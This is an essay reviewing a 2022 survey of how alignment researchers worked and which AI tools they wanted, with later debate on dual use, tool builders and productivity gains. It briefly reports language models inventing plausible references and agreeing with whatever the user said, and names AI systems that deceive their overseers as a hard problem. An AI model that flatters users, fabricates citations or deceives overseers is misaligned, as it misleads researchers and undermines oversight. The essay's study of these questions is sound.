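# The 2022 survey of how alignment researchers work and which AI tools they wanted

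## Who ran the survey, why, and how far can 22 answers be trusted?

In March 2022 a small team from AI Safety Camp, a programme that mostly helps junior researchers enter the field, asked alignment researchers how they worked and which AI tools would help them. Jacques Thibodeau, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Logan Riggs and a researcher who uses the pseudonym Janus published the results on the discussion site LessWrong on 19 December 2022. They received 22 responses and also interviewed a few people.

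Alignment research aims to make AI systems, including ones more capable than people, pursue what people intend. The field was small in 2022. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, an overview from that year, listed 30 alignment researchers at OpenAI (compared with 100 people working to make AI more powerful) and 11 research staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's older organisations. Some researchers did conceptual alignment research, which relies mostly on argument, definition and mathematics, while others ran experiments on models. Interpretability, the study of how the inner workings of a neural network produce its outputs, is mostly experimental.

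Researchers posted much of this work on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research with close links to LessWrong, and never published it in a journal. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), a study from the same project, collected 2,138 posts from the forum and 707 manuscripts from the preprint server arXiv.

The team had in mind GPT-3, a language model (an AI system trained to continue text) that OpenAI had released in 2020. In its base form, GPT-3 did not reliably follow instructions. Users had to write an opening that would naturally lead into the answer they wanted, and the result depended a lot on how well they wrote it. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks before the survey results, so the team wrote its questions before such chatbots were in common use.

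### The announcement

The team announced the survey on 22 March 2022 and invited established and prospective alignment researchers to fill in a form or book a call. It planned to build a suite of tools and wanted to know which ones to build. The nearest existing product was Elicit, a research assistant from the organisation Ought that used language models to help people work through academic papers. The team said its motivation was similar, but it wanted to keep a human more closely involved and tailor the tools to alignment research.

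It gave a few examples. One tool would summarize existing research or expand a rough outline into a draft post for the Alignment Forum. Another would help with brainstorming by producing counterexamples, counterarguments or new directions. The long-run ambitions were much larger and included "oracle" AI, which only answers questions, and "microscope" AI, which people would study for what it has learned without letting it act in the world.

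The authors were already optimistic about AI tools, partly because of their own experience using language models for writing and brainstorming. Thibodeau, who posts as jacquesthibs, was also new to the field. In *jacquesthibs's Quick takes*, a running page of notes, he says he began technical safety work in January 2022, after a job as a data scientist at the Canada Energy Regulator.

### Why start before the models were good enough?

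The team called its project "accelerating alignment", by which it meant using AI to speed up alignment research. It wanted both augmentation and automation. Augmentation means giving human researchers AI tools, such as a program that summarises papers, while they still do the main thinking. Automation means AI systems that carry out research themselves. A good brainstorming tool might fall somewhere in between. The team said neither idea was new, and pointed to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and to OpenAI, where Jan Leike had been arguing for automated alignment research for some time.

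The team added an argument about timing, based on a model it called "GPT-(N-1)". If GPT-N is the first model powerful enough to be dangerous, GPT-(N-1) is the one just before it, which would be very useful for research and the last chance to use such a model in relative safety. Capabilities researchers would have access to it too, so the team wanted alignment researchers to be the ones ready to use it, with interfaces already coded, a data pipeline running and engineers in place. It said it hoped people would use such tools disproportionately for alignment during the first six months after GPT-(N-1) came out. The team ran the survey because learning what researchers need takes time and can be done with weaker models.

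This argument works only if alignment researchers can exploit a new model about as well as capabilities researchers can. *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work*, a later forum post, disputes that. Its author expects AI to speed up capabilities research long before it can meaningfully help with alignment, because capabilities work is easier to specify and check. Researchers can measure whether a matrix multiplication got faster, but they disagree about what would count as progress on alignment. If this is right, six months of preparation could be too small an advantage to matter. One commenter under the post argued that if AI would otherwise help alignment too late, researchers should start automating alignment work as soon as possible. The commenter granted that this fails if no amount of effort can shift the balance, so the real disagreement seems to be about whether effort can shift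 it.

### The dual-use problem

A tool that speeds up safety research may also speed up work on more capable AI. In its announcement, the team called this dual-use problem a central danger. It responded by tailoring the tools to the AI safety community and keeping most of the project private, including the methods, though it published its dataset of alignment texts.

In a short post, speaking only for himself, Riggs wrote that such tools would do more harm than good, especially if their makers gave them to everybody or had a commercial incentive to do so. His case for going ahead was differential impact, meaning that the tools must help alignment researchers more than they help anyone else. Restricting access is one way to achieve this. It also helps that much of the work was specific to alignment, such as collecting the field's texts and learning how its researchers work. But Riggs did not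 think secrecy was completely reliable. OpenAI had released a feature for inserting text into the middle of a passage without explaining how it worked, and people he worked with reproduced it once they knew it was possible.

Riggs also considered counterfactual impact, or what would happen if the project never existed. Companies such as OpenAI, Cohere and Jasper had strong economic reasons to build similar products and would probably do it sooner and better. He called this a good point, and claimed only that a team with engineers, code and data in place could quickly bring each advance into alignment researchers' work.

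These arguments conflict somewhat. If companies will sell general research tools anyway, capabilities researchers will get them whatever the team does, so keeping a homemade version private prevents little harm, but building one also adds little. The part still worth building is the part specific to alignment, which is also the safest to publish. One survey respondent worried about the general part. They expected tools for understanding large bodies of scientific literature to do little for alignment and perhaps to speed up harmful research. They thought the field's bottleneck might be understanding half-formed ideas from a few people who know what they are doing.

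Thibodeau's policy had hardly changed three years later. In April 2025 he was raising money for Coordinal Research, a new organisation for automating safety research. In the proposal, which he posted as jacquesthibs, he promised to keep the core infrastructure private and open it only to vetted alignment researchers. The same month, in *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, he wrote that founders hear the objection that automated research is "just capabilities", and said his team would want to be especially careful in this area. He was also unsure how much to tell the leading labs. *All of jacquesthibs's Comments + Replies* includes his discussion of this with the alignment researcher Abram Demski, who leaned towards sharing. Demski reasoned that if a lab is going to build superintelligence first regardless, you want it to have whatever safety technology you have, even if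 that technology also advances capabilities.

The commenter who wanted to hurry went further and called the dual-use worry overblown, arguing that the labs were already automating AI research at full speed. By 2026 that premise had good support. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) states that frontier models now contribute to the development of their successors, and Lermen (2026) cites a prediction by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, of a fully automated research system by 2028. This makes the harm from one more outside tool look smaller, but it is much weaker evidence about 2022, when the labs had no such systems.

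Many alignment researchers seem to have reached a similar position by 2024, when the company AE Studio surveyed about 125 of them. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that respondents generally disagreed that alignment research should be avoided if it might advance capabilities. Respondents also wrongly predicted that their colleagues would see alignment and capabilities work as incompatible. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop interpret the results as showing that researchers think capabilities work is moving too fast for alignment research to add much to it, but respondents may have had other reasons.

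### What the team asked, and whom it reached

The 2022 survey had 15 questions, all optional, in four parts:

- Questions 1 to 5 covered the respondents themselves: where they worked, how experienced they were, what kind of alignment work they did, where they published and how much time they had spent with GPT models.
- Questions 6 to 11 covered daily work, including the sources of insights and the worst bottlenecks.
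- Questions 12 and 13 covered possible AI tools. The team told respondents to assume that the tools would actually work.
- Questions 14 and 15 invited speculation, for instance about what an alignment textbook from 100 years in the future would contain.

The authors showed the results of most closed questions as charts and gave few of the numbers in the text. They do report that the 22 respondents gave 28 answers about where they worked, because they could tick more than one box (an academic might also hold an independent grant). About half communicated their research mainly on the Alignment Forum. Thibodeau wanted more academics involved in this kind of work.

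The authors asked about time spent with GPT models because they expected that most researchers, including alignment researchers, were underrating GPT-3. They argued that people who dismissed it had usually spent very little time with it or given it terrible prompts, while a skilled user could bring out abilities that most prompts don't. They even thought such a user might start to see how generative models could automate alignment research. Parts of this view have aged well, but the authors don't report any comparison between experienced and inexperienced users that would test it.

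Thibodeau then used GPT-3 to read the open answers and write down the key points, to save time. GPT-3 could take in only a few pages at once, so it probably worked through the answers in pieces, and models of that generation easily dropped or merged points. The authors describe no check of its summaries against the originals. They list some of the resulting themes from most to least common, but mostly without counts (a question about note-taking software is an exception). The verbatim quotations are more reliable, although someone selected them. Thibodeau offered the full spreadsheet of answers to anyone who asked.

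### What a sample of 22 can support

The answers are decent evidence that a given problem or wish existed among alignment researchers, and poor evidence of how common it was. Suppose 11 of the 22 people mention the same problem. A standard way to judge what this implies about the whole field is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

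Here $\hat{p}$ is the share in the sample (0.5), $n$ is the number of people (22), and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 31% to 69%, so the problem could affect anywhere from a third to two thirds of the field.

Rankings are even less reliable. If 7 of 22 people mention some other problem, its interval runs from about 16% to 53%. That overlaps heavily with the first problem's interval, and another 22 people could easily have put the two in the opposite order. Even if nobody raised a complaint, 15% of the field could share it. Because every question was optional, the real number of answers was often below 22. And when a question is open, a person who doesn't mention a problem may still have it.

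All of this assumes a random sample, but the team posted an invitation on the forums and surveyed whoever responded. Someone who clicks on a post about language-model tools for alignment is probably keener on such tools than the average researcher. Recruiting on the forums also limited who could answer. About half of respondents published mainly on the Alignment Forum, but this is hard to interpret because it was one of the places where the team recruited. No formula corrects for these biases, and more responses from the same source would not have fixed them.

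AE Studio's survey was almost six times larger but had the same weakness in how it recruited people. With 125 respondents, a 50% share has a confidence interval of roughly 41% to 59%. But AE Studio recruited virtually all of them through a post on LessWrong, which offered a $40 donation to charity for each eligible respondent. A commenter who had quit the survey partway through, finding it long and some of its questions poorly phrased, guessed that the people who finished it were more junior and less involved in the field than the label "alignment researcher" suggests. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year, and it listed employers that respondents had named, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

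This reply seems to me to answer part of the complaint.

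## How did the researchers say they worked, and what slowed them down?

In questions 6 to 11, the team asked which tasks people did, how much time each took, where their insights came from, where they kept their notes and what frustrated them most. According to the authors' summary, respondents spent most of their time reading, discussing ideas with colleagues, writing and brainstorming. This summary combines two kinds of researcher whose days look quite different, so the authors also gave a separate task list for each.

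### How they spent their time

Conceptual researchers said they mostly read and wrote. Their list of activities runs roughly from most to least time spent. It starts with reading papers and reading and commenting on the Alignment Forum, followed by writing notes to summarise research or connect ideas, and writing blog posts. The later items are "deconfusion" (working out what a vague concept like "goal" or "agent" should mean), thinking, mathematical proofs and discussions with colleagues.

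Programmers and interpretability researchers spent by far the most time on coding and debugging. They mentioned getting programs to run on several graphics processors at once, getting reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) to work, and staring at plots of a network's internal numbers. They also read and talked about alignment, and read software documentation.

Some respondents gave percentages. Each of these describes one person, and they are too few and too varied to average:

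- One person spent 70–75% of their interpretability time on coding and debugging.
- One, who ran reinforcement learning experiments, spent 50% on programming, 20% on reading and 15% on developing ideas.
- One spent 45% on writing and editing blog posts.
- One spent 60% on thinking alone.
- One spent 20% on staring into space and letting ideas surface.
- One spent 15% on finished write-ups, maybe 10% on reading and maybe 5% on talking to knowledgeable people.
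- One spent less than 2% on discussing ideas.

The person running reinforcement learning experiments warned that the split of their time probably varied wildly from week to week, and thought that developing ideas, which got the least time, probably had the most impact. The person who stared into space was often conscious only of thinking hard about some maths or philosophy problem. Language models need some text to start from, so it is hard to see how one could help with this part of the work.

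### Where insights came from

The team asked respondents when they got most of their insights. The most common answer was talking to others, followed in order by reading, writing, thinking, and switching off (in the shower or on a walk). The team also concluded from question 8, about the impact of other people's ideas, that discussion and feedback were very valuable even though they took little time.

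The survey's own summary of question 6 puts discussion among the main uses of time, but the individual reports support the claim that it takes little. Only two people estimated the share, at maybe 5% and less than 2%, and both thought discussion was very important. Discussion with colleagues also comes fairly low on both task lists.

Respondents gave several reasons why conversation helps. One said that ideas bounce around and change unpredictably, which raises new questions and associations. Another got brief research prompts from conversations, wrote them in a notebook, and later expanded them into tree-structured notes, adding detail to any branch that needed it. If the result looked good, they turned it into an Alignment Forum post. Writing for an audience forced them to make their assumptions clear, and publishing let other people give feedback or take the idea further. A third read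 the field's leading theorists, built up a picture of what each one believed, tried that picture out on people nearby, and then checked it against what happened in machine learning.

In all of these accounts, conversation is one step among several, and much of the remaining work happens alone. One respondent said that insights usually come after a conversation, while they are digesting it, so doubling the time spent talking probably wouldn't double the number of insights. The ranking is also based on how many people mentioned a source, not how many insights it produced. Still, the respondent who spent under 2% of their time on the activity they valued most would probably benefit from more of it. The obstacle was that they didn't yet have a network of people to talk to.

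The authors suggested that tools could help researchers interact more, either with each other or with an AI assistant. One respondent said they got little from other people's writing because they were bad at understanding it, and wanted someone to sit down and explain everything to them. A good enough assistant could do this, but it would be less help to someone who hopes that another researcher will spend months on their idea.

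Respondents differed in how much thinking they did while writing. The person who spent 45% of their time on blog posts mostly worked out ideas while writing, and only partly recorded ideas that were already clear. Another found writing useful for clarifying existing ideas but rarely had new ones that way. A third thought about and discussed a topic until they really understood it, then wrote the entire post in one sitting. A program that produces a full draft would save the third person some typing, but it could replace much of the first person's thinking.

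One researcher often got new ideas from reading, while another got little from it unless they had already been thinking about the topic, when they found other people's views very valuable. The second researcher would gain more from a tool that finds texts related to their current problem than from a general digest of new research.

### Notes and drafts

Respondents named these tools for organising their notes and writing:

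| Tool | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Google Docs | 11 |
| Pen and paper | 6 |
| Roam (a program for linked notes) | 5 |
| Obsidian, Notion, plain text files, the LessWrong editor | 3 each |
| reMarkable (a tablet for handwriting), whiteboard | 2 each |
| Eleven others, including Word, Overleaf and Discord | 1 each |

At most 22 people mentioned tools a total of 49 times, so the average respondent used at least two. One said they wrote in Google Docs when others would read the result, because documents there are easy to share and to paste into the forums. They used Obsidian for private notes and paper or a whiteboard for maths. Another drafted in Google Docs and the LessWrong editor, took notes in Roam, and used paper for temporary notes and diagrams. A third made a first pass at most things in Roam but complained that they were hard to export to other formats.

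Researchers kept their rough ideas in Roam, Obsidian or a paper notebook, and mostly used Google Docs once the ideas were ready to share. An AI tool that worked only in Google Docs, the obvious place to start, would therefore mostly help after the author had already made many of the important decisions. To help earlier, a builder would have to support several programs with few users each, or persuade people to move their notes, and would still miss whatever they wrote on paper.

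### What slowed them down

Question 11 asked respondents for their largest or most frustrating bottlenecks. The authors sorted the answers into reading; writing; finding ideas and problems; coding and experiments; mathematics and machine learning; and other bottlenecks, including lack of feedback.

The wording of the question probably influenced this list. The team gave three examples of possible bottlenecks: too many papers to read, slow writing, and difficulty generating research ideas. The first three groups in the results match these examples, in the same order. The team doesn't say it ranked the groups, so listing reading first is weak evidence that it was the worst problem.

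Researchers had a lot to read. *Understanding AI alignment research* counted fewer than 20 articles on the Alignment Forum and arXiv in 2017 and over 400 a year by 2022. Some of this growth came from the forum's opening in 2018, though the team suspected that its collection had missed many recent arXiv papers. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv, so anyone who wanted both had to follow both sites.

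Respondents also said that the signal-to-noise ratio was getting worse, which a count of articles can't confirm. One dealt with this by skipping most of the Alignment Forum, which they thought didn't address the core of the problem, and following a few people they knew. Others had trouble finding relevant work. One wanted to know whether somebody had already had the same idea "but with different names for everything". Keyword search is bad at finding such work because the searcher doesn't know which terms the other person used.

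People found writing slow. They struggled to decide what to write, to explain ideas accessibly, to edit, and to set aside time for it.

Respondents also found it hard to choose what to work on. They mentioned formulating problems, picking a strategic direction and getting stuck while brainstorming. One found it really hard to come up with concrete experiments that would advance theory and avoid what they called "substitution hazard", which seems to mean replacing the question you care about with an easier one that resembles it. An interviewee similarly wanted more experiments that would lead to progress on theory, for example on inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system ends up pursuing the goal its designers trained it for.

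One respondent who complained about coding said that a large code base is very difficult for one person, and that with $N$ collaborators the work becomes more than $N$ times easier. Collaborators can do many small, boring tasks in parallel. An individual has to do them one after another and relearn any part of the code they haven't touched for a while, which takes time even when the task is small. In a group, somebody has usually worked on that part recently.

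Suppose a project has four parts that each need two hours of work, and relearning a part takes one hour. One person working through all four needs $4 \times (2 + 1) = 12$ hours. Four people who each know their own part finish in two hours, which is six times faster. This leaves out coordination time, so it can't hold for arbitrarily large groups, but it's plausible for going from one person to a few. The respondent wanted tools based on code-writing models and help finding collaborators. They said AI Safety Camp provided some of that help, but only at certain times.

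Ordinary software can also remove some of this work. Neel Nanda built TransformerLens, a code library for interpretability, because he was frustrated with the existing open-source tools. Degen (2026), in *What open source tooling does AI safety research need right now*, uses it as the model for the kind of project a new survey should look for.

Another respondent had far too many ideas to organise, so when they faced a problem they couldn't find the relevant old ones. They also kept some notes on paper for security, which ruled out keyword search. An AI tool that could match new problems to old notes would help them find relevant ideas, but only if they let it read the notes. It could do little with the paper notes unless the researcher trusted it enough to digitise them.

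Some complaints were about mathematics, from formalizing an intuition to proving a theorem. One respondent said that once you can put an idea into words, you have to find a suitable mathematical model, guess what might be true in it, and look for a proof or disproof. Another found proving theorems hard but enjoyable, and another called infra-Bayesianism, a demanding mathematical theory of learning and decision-making under uncertainty, "scary".

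Finally, people lacked feedback and collaborators. One respondent thought their biggest bottleneck was not knowing whether an idea was good or worth sharing, and said this was probably why they liked collaboration so much. Alignment Forum posts do tend to have a single author or a team of fewer than five, according to *Understanding AI alignment research*, although the forum didn't let all users list co-authors until 2019.

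### A broader list of complaints

Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, ran its own survey in 2022 on "pain points" in AI safety and in effective altruism, a movement that funds and staffs much of the field. It hoped for at least 40 interviews and 100 responses, and welcomed anyone who considered themselves associated with AI safety research. A team member later commented under AE Studio's *Survey for alignment researchers!* that it had received "quite a few answers". The resulting list of pain points doesn't show how many people reported each one, so readers can't tell which were most common.

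As in the tools survey, people found it hard to keep up with research and wanted more feedback from top researchers. But most of the complaints on Apart's list are about the field as a whole, including unclear definitions, a pessimistic culture, insecure academic careers, too few supervisors and a shortage of benchmarks. Apart invited any professional or personal complaint, while the AI Safety Camp team asked which processes could be more efficient, and few people would mention a lack of supervisors in response to that.

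According to Apart's list, researchers find it hard to evaluate how good their proposed solutions are. If so, having more colleagues may only partly solve the lack of feedback, because those colleagues may not know whether an idea is good either.

### Would it help to speed up what people already do?

The authors warned that they had asked how alignment researchers currently work, and that this is very likely not the best way to work. They wanted to improve workflows in order to solve alignment, and thought this was partly why the AI company Conjecture had a team studying how researchers produce knowledge.

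That team had just interviewed a handful of alignment researchers, including John Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy and Evan Hubinger. Shimi (2022), in *Methodological Therapy*, lists in descending order the four activities they most often described as difficult and demanding: running experiments, formalising intuitions, combining separate insights into a coherent picture, and proving theorems. Reading and writing are not on the list, perhaps because the interviewees were mostly more established, but their absence is another reason to doubt that reading was the main bottleneck.

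Shimi argues that making these four activities faster could be a mistake, because scientists have sometimes managed without each of them. Einstein developed relativity from known physical laws, without running new experiments. Faraday found the main principles of electromagnetism through careful experiments and pictures of lines of force, with no formal theory. Complexity theorists have gathered evidence that P and NP differ (roughly, that some problems are easy to check but hard to solve) without a proof.

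These examples show that researchers can sometimes do without an activity, but not that alignment researchers could. The known laws Einstein used were based on other people's experiments, and alignment has so few established results that it's unclear what would serve the same purpose. Shimi's team also accepted that replacing a researcher's method without understanding what it was good for could slow the researcher down. The argument works better as advice to toolmakers, who should ask what a researcher is trying to find out before automating the step the researcher complains about.

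## Which AI tools did they want, and would those tools have helped?

In question 12, the team described several possible AI tools, told respondents to assume that the tools worked, and asked how strongly they agreed that each one would make them more productive in alignment work. This assumption kept people from marking down a good idea because of the limits of models at the time, but it also means that a builder can't use the ratings to decide what to build first. One commenter on the announcement, *A survey of tool use and workflows in alignment research*, had guessed that a model trained on the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of the field's research, would summarise even blog posts badly.

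The authors described only three of the results in words. Many respondents strongly agreed that they would benefit from an AI version of their favourite alignment researcher that could comment on their drafts. The authors also saw value in summaries of alignment research, though they seem to have inferred this partly from complaints about having too much to read. Respondents were less interested in a mirror of the Alignment Forum where GPT would write the posts and comments and people would vote on which ones to copy to the real forum. One respondent thought it would be entertaining but possibly distracting.

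The enthusiasm for an AI version of a favourite researcher fits what respondents said about the value of conversation and feedback. Someone suggested that combining all the favourites would be better than using any one of them. Either version would be hard to get right. A model with access to everything a researcher wrote can probably reproduce that researcher's usual objections, but respondents also wanted to know whether a new idea was any good, and old posts are less useful for judging that.

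### What they asked for

Question 13 asked for comments and for other tools people would find more valuable. Many requests were about reading. Respondents wanted summaries of their own and other people's writing, better search and recommendations, and an overview of what the field had done and who was working on what. One wanted each post or paper to have a chatbot that could answer questions about it.

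The interviewees made similar requests. One wanted a chatbot to cite the relevant papers whenever it made a claim, which mattered because models often invented references. In *LLMs for alignment research*, Demski (2024) says that when he asked for papers on a very niche topic, the answers were usually made up but so plausible that he had to search for them to tell. Another request was for a tool that shows which ideas in a new paper the reader hasn't seen in other papers. This is harder than summarising, because the tool has to account for what that person has already read.

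For writing, one respondent saw huge potential in a version of GitHub Copilot that suggests ordinary text, rather than code, as you type. Another wanted a tool that could rewrite a section in the middle of a draft based on the text before and after it. Interviewees suggested having the AI comment in the margin, as in Google Docs, so that it's clear which passage each comment refers to. They also suggested a tool that turns a recorded conversation into a blog post, which looks especially useful for people who get their ideas by talking and then struggle to write them up.

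The team also proposed a tool that expands a rough outline into a full post. One respondent said it would be most useful for expanding an argument far enough to show whether it works, and for fixing it if it doesn't. They didn't want a "Clever Arguer" that fills the gaps as convincingly as possible. This is a serious risk, because a model that continues text will produce a fluent paragraph whether or not the step it covers is valid.

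Programmers asked for code-writing models and for debugging tools suited to alignment work. The authors noted that some of this was happening anyway. One interviewee wanted a tool more like a graduate student that would read widely about interfaces, help think of new ones, run experiments on them and write a report.

The most detailed requests came from people who work with arguments and mathematics:

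- One respondent described an argument map with AI suggestions. The user would enter a question and organise possible answers, including some from GPT, and possible ways of splitting the question into smaller ones. It would also suggest proof tactics, such as assuming the opposite of what you want to prove, and ideally pass the real work to an automated theorem prover.
- Another wanted a mathematics specialist that writes editable formulas, turns intuitive ideas into mathematics, proposes conjectures and tries to prove them. It would explain the results in English when the user got lost, and ideally know about alignment too.

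Smaller wishes included a flashcard generator, help getting unstuck while brainstorming, and an "AI friend" to keep the user motivated and organised.

The team hoped that the speculative questions at the end would inspire more ambitious tools. Question 14 asked what people would do with hundreds of simulated copies of themselves or of their favourite researcher. Several would have the copies work on interpretability, and one would have them fully understand a small network, then move to larger ones while assigning more and more copies to automating the process. Others would have them study neighbouring fields or refute bad proposals, which one respondent thought GPT-3 could already do. This was in effect a question about automation, and respondents gave the copies whole research programmes, whereas in question 13 they had mostly asked for help with single steps. They imagined that the future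 textbook in question 15 would contain a core theory, precise definitions of words like "goal" and "agent", and engineering instructions for building an aligned system. One expected a chapter on early proposals, followed by a chapter on the impossibility theorems that ruled out most of them.

### What worried them

Two respondents feared that easier writing would make good ideas harder to find. One expected more "undigested thoughts", though they admitted that writing wasn't their own bottleneck. The other thought readers would find it harder to filter posts and might overlook good ideas from newcomers. According to The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind*, a study in *Science* found that researchers who adopted language models began posting a third to a half more papers, though that count doesn't show whether quality fell. If everyone increased their output this much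 and nobody read more, the average paper would get 25% to 33% less attention. The study found the largest gains among non-native English speakers, so the tools may also help some outsiders publish good ideas.

Another respondent thought the most valuable tools would need such capable AI that they would arrive too late to be useful. A forum user later gave the example of an AI that could summarise the debates between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo on how hard alignment is, so well that both accepted the summary and every reader understood both positions. If such an AI existed, the user would expect artificial general intelligence within five years at most, even though a debate summariser wouldn't make research ten times faster. The user concluded that anyone counting on AI assistants should decide early exactly what to ask them. This worry applies much less to modest tools like better search,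 but respondents were more excited about other tools.

The respondent who expected literature tools to help other fields more than alignment had a point about most of the tools people wanted, since a chemist could also use a chatbot for research papers. Demski's experience supports a version of this objection. He found models useful for programming because he could keep pointing out errors until the code worked. When he tried to discuss mathematical and philosophical alignment work with them, he got "garbage". The models agreed with whatever he said and summarised it back to him, and their attempts at structured reasoning were usually wrong. He found the contrast puzzling because both tasks involve translating ordinary language into something formal.

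Demski had run no systematic experiments and mostly described versions of Claude from before March 2024. A commenter replied that many safety researchers also do a lot of normal machine learning and mathematics, where general tools do help. *Recent AI experiences* is a later account of writing a theory paper with AI. The author kept all earlier drafts in the model's context and still wrote most of the paper, but less of the mathematical notation.

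Demski proposed pairing safety researchers with engineers, who would build tools and improve them using the researchers' feedback. He wanted the researchers to have their own approach to alignment, so that the project would accelerate something other than itself. When a commenter objected that everyone would like an AI collaborator, he replied that training on safety researchers' feedback would mostly improve the model at helping with safety research. He conceded that connecting models to proof software was a more general capability and so more concerning.

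### Who should build the tools?

In March 2023 John Wentworth, one of the researchers Shimi's team had interviewed, argued that most people who wanted to build AI tools for alignment had the wrong background. He thought such tools could help a fair amount. But most would-be builders had almost no experience of alignment's hard problems, such as AI systems that deceive their overseers, and he suspected that many had turned to tools to avoid working on them. They would therefore build things that missed the real bottlenecks. His examples run from the least to the best informed builder:

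- A builder offers a program that makes a language model produce random ideas. Wentworth replies that random ideas are the last thing the field lacks.
- A builder offers a better programming environment. He would try it, but coding an experiment takes him hours to days, while working out which experiment would be useful takes weeks to months.
- A builder offers a theorem prover. Most of his work is finding the right mathematical definition or measurement for a vague idea. A prover can tell him that a definition won't give him the theorem he wants, but not how close it came.
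- A builder trains a model to suggest such definitions. He looks at the training examples and finds them ad hoc, because whoever chose them didn't know what a good one looks like.

He compared the builders to founders of a company that makes products for biology laboratories. He guessed that if none of the founders had worked in a laboratory, their chance of making something really useful would fall about tenfold even if they studied their users carefully, and by a factor of 100 to 1,000 if they didn't.

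The 2022 survey was a user study. By Wentworth's guesses, it could have improved an inexperienced team's chances by 10 to 100 times and still left them ten times lower than an experienced team's. His examples show that surveys have limits, because respondents can report that coding is slow much more easily than they can explain what makes a definition good. Wentworth advised builders to do alignment research first, then make a prototype for one or a few people and improve it quickly. He would start with tools that display what strong researchers keep track of in their heads, such as the concrete example they have in mind while working through mathematics.

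Thibodeau mostly agreed. He had already spent six months away from building tools to gain research experience at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and didn't think this was long enough. He planned to keep doing research while building tools to address bottlenecks in his own work, so that at least he would use them.

Another commenter doubted that inexperience was such a handicap, guessing that it made success 30–80% less likely. They pointed out that most products that have sped up research, such as Google Scholar, code assistants and calculators, serve many fields, so their makers can't have been experts in all of them. They called this evidence weak, since they might not have heard of successful tools for a single narrow field. The evidence also gives Thibodeau's case little support, because the commenter estimated that even the best of these products made research perhaps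 1.3 to 2 times faster.

Some replies defended the tools. One commenter thought random ideas could help people who keep thinking in the same direction, as long as they still chose which ideas to follow. The commenter also said that not knowing which mathematics already exists held them back, and recalled that the developers of infra-Bayesianism had worked out some known results from scratch. A survey respondent had complained of the same problem. A search tool that recognises the same idea under a different name would help with this.

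### How much faster could research get?

Wentworth thought these tools could plausibly double a researcher's productivity or, optimistically, multiply it by 5–10. He meant productivity on the steps that limit progress on the hard problems, and he expected larger gains in general coding or writing speed. He thought the gains were limited because most of the important thinking still goes through a person. Thibodeau was aiming for at least a tenfold increase, or else for some specific breakthroughs.

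Neither of them calculated this from the survey, but the time shares in the answers to question 6 allow a rough estimate. If a task takes a share $p$ of someone's time and a tool makes it $s$ times faster, their work as a whole gets faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If someone spends half their time coding and a tool makes coding ten times faster, their work still takes 55% of the original time (50% for everything else and 5% for coding), so they work about 1.8 times faster overall. The table shows the same calculation for other respondents.

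| Respondent | Task that gets faster | Share of time | Gain if the task is 10 times faster | Gain if it takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran reinforcement learning experiments | Coding | 50% | 1.8x | 2x |
| Did interpretability | Coding and debugging | 70–75% | 2.7–3.1x | 3.3–4x |
| Wrote blog posts | Writing and editing | 45% | 1.7x | 1.8x |
| Ran reinforcement learning experiments | Reading | 20% | 1.2x | 1.25x |
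| Thought alone 60% of the time | Everything else | 40% | 1.6x | 1.7x |

The interpretability researcher's share covers only their interpretability work, so their overall gain would be smaller if they also did other things. For the person who thinks alone, no tool for the rest of their work can speed them up by more than about 1.7 times overall. People liked summaries, but based on the reading figures, summaries would save this respondent at most a fifth of their time.

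The formula assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks as before. But people who can code faster will run more experiments and may need to think less about which ones to run. Kwa (2026), who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, allowed for this in a calculation with real data. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were adding 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped with nothing else. If the other half were a strict bottleneck, code output could at most have doubled. A standard economic model in which extra code still adds value, but at a diminishing rate, gives a gain of $8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$ times. In the same model, the respondent who codes half the time would gain about 3.2 times from coding ten times faster, compared with 1.8 in the table.

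Kwa's best guess was lower, at about 2.5 times, because AI may write longer code for the same result and people may produce code that is barely useful. Some colleagues at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them 3 times as fast. When asked how much AI increased the value of their work, their median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. One likely reason for the gap is that people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data.

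Even these answers may be too high, since people in an earlier METR experiment overestimated how much time AI saved them. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that seven of its technical staff did their AI-assisted coding tasks about 1.5 to 13 times faster, but its author believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower. These estimates are roughly in line with Wentworth's guess of 2 times, although these people were mostly not working on the problems he had in mind.

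His limit applies only while a person does the main thinking. Anthropic has since built teams of AI agents that propose ideas and run experiments on well-specified alignment problems. This leaves researchers more time for vaguer problems.

The calculation also leaves out the benefit of better ideas. The respondent who spent less than 2% of their time discussing ideas could save almost none of that time with an AI version of their favourite researcher, and would probably spend more time talking. But if the AI pointed out a fatal flaw in a six-month project during the first week, it would save them most of the six months.

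## Were the tools built, and which wishes have been met by 2026?

The team finished a collection of alignment texts in June 2022, six months before it published the survey results. Besides the forum posts and arXiv papers, *Understanding AI alignment research* lists 1,326 posts from blogs and personal websites, 582 wiki entries, 494 transcripts of talks and interviews, 420 newsletter summaries, 372 other papers and reports, and 23 books. The dataset came to some 54 million words, including material the team collected for comparison, which was mostly general LessWrong posts (about 28,000 of them).

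To find new papers automatically, the team also trained a classifier to tell alignment papers from the other papers they cite. The team ran it on the AI section of arXiv and added 4,621 papers. Given one paper of each kind, the classifier scores the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so some of the added papers probably don't belong.

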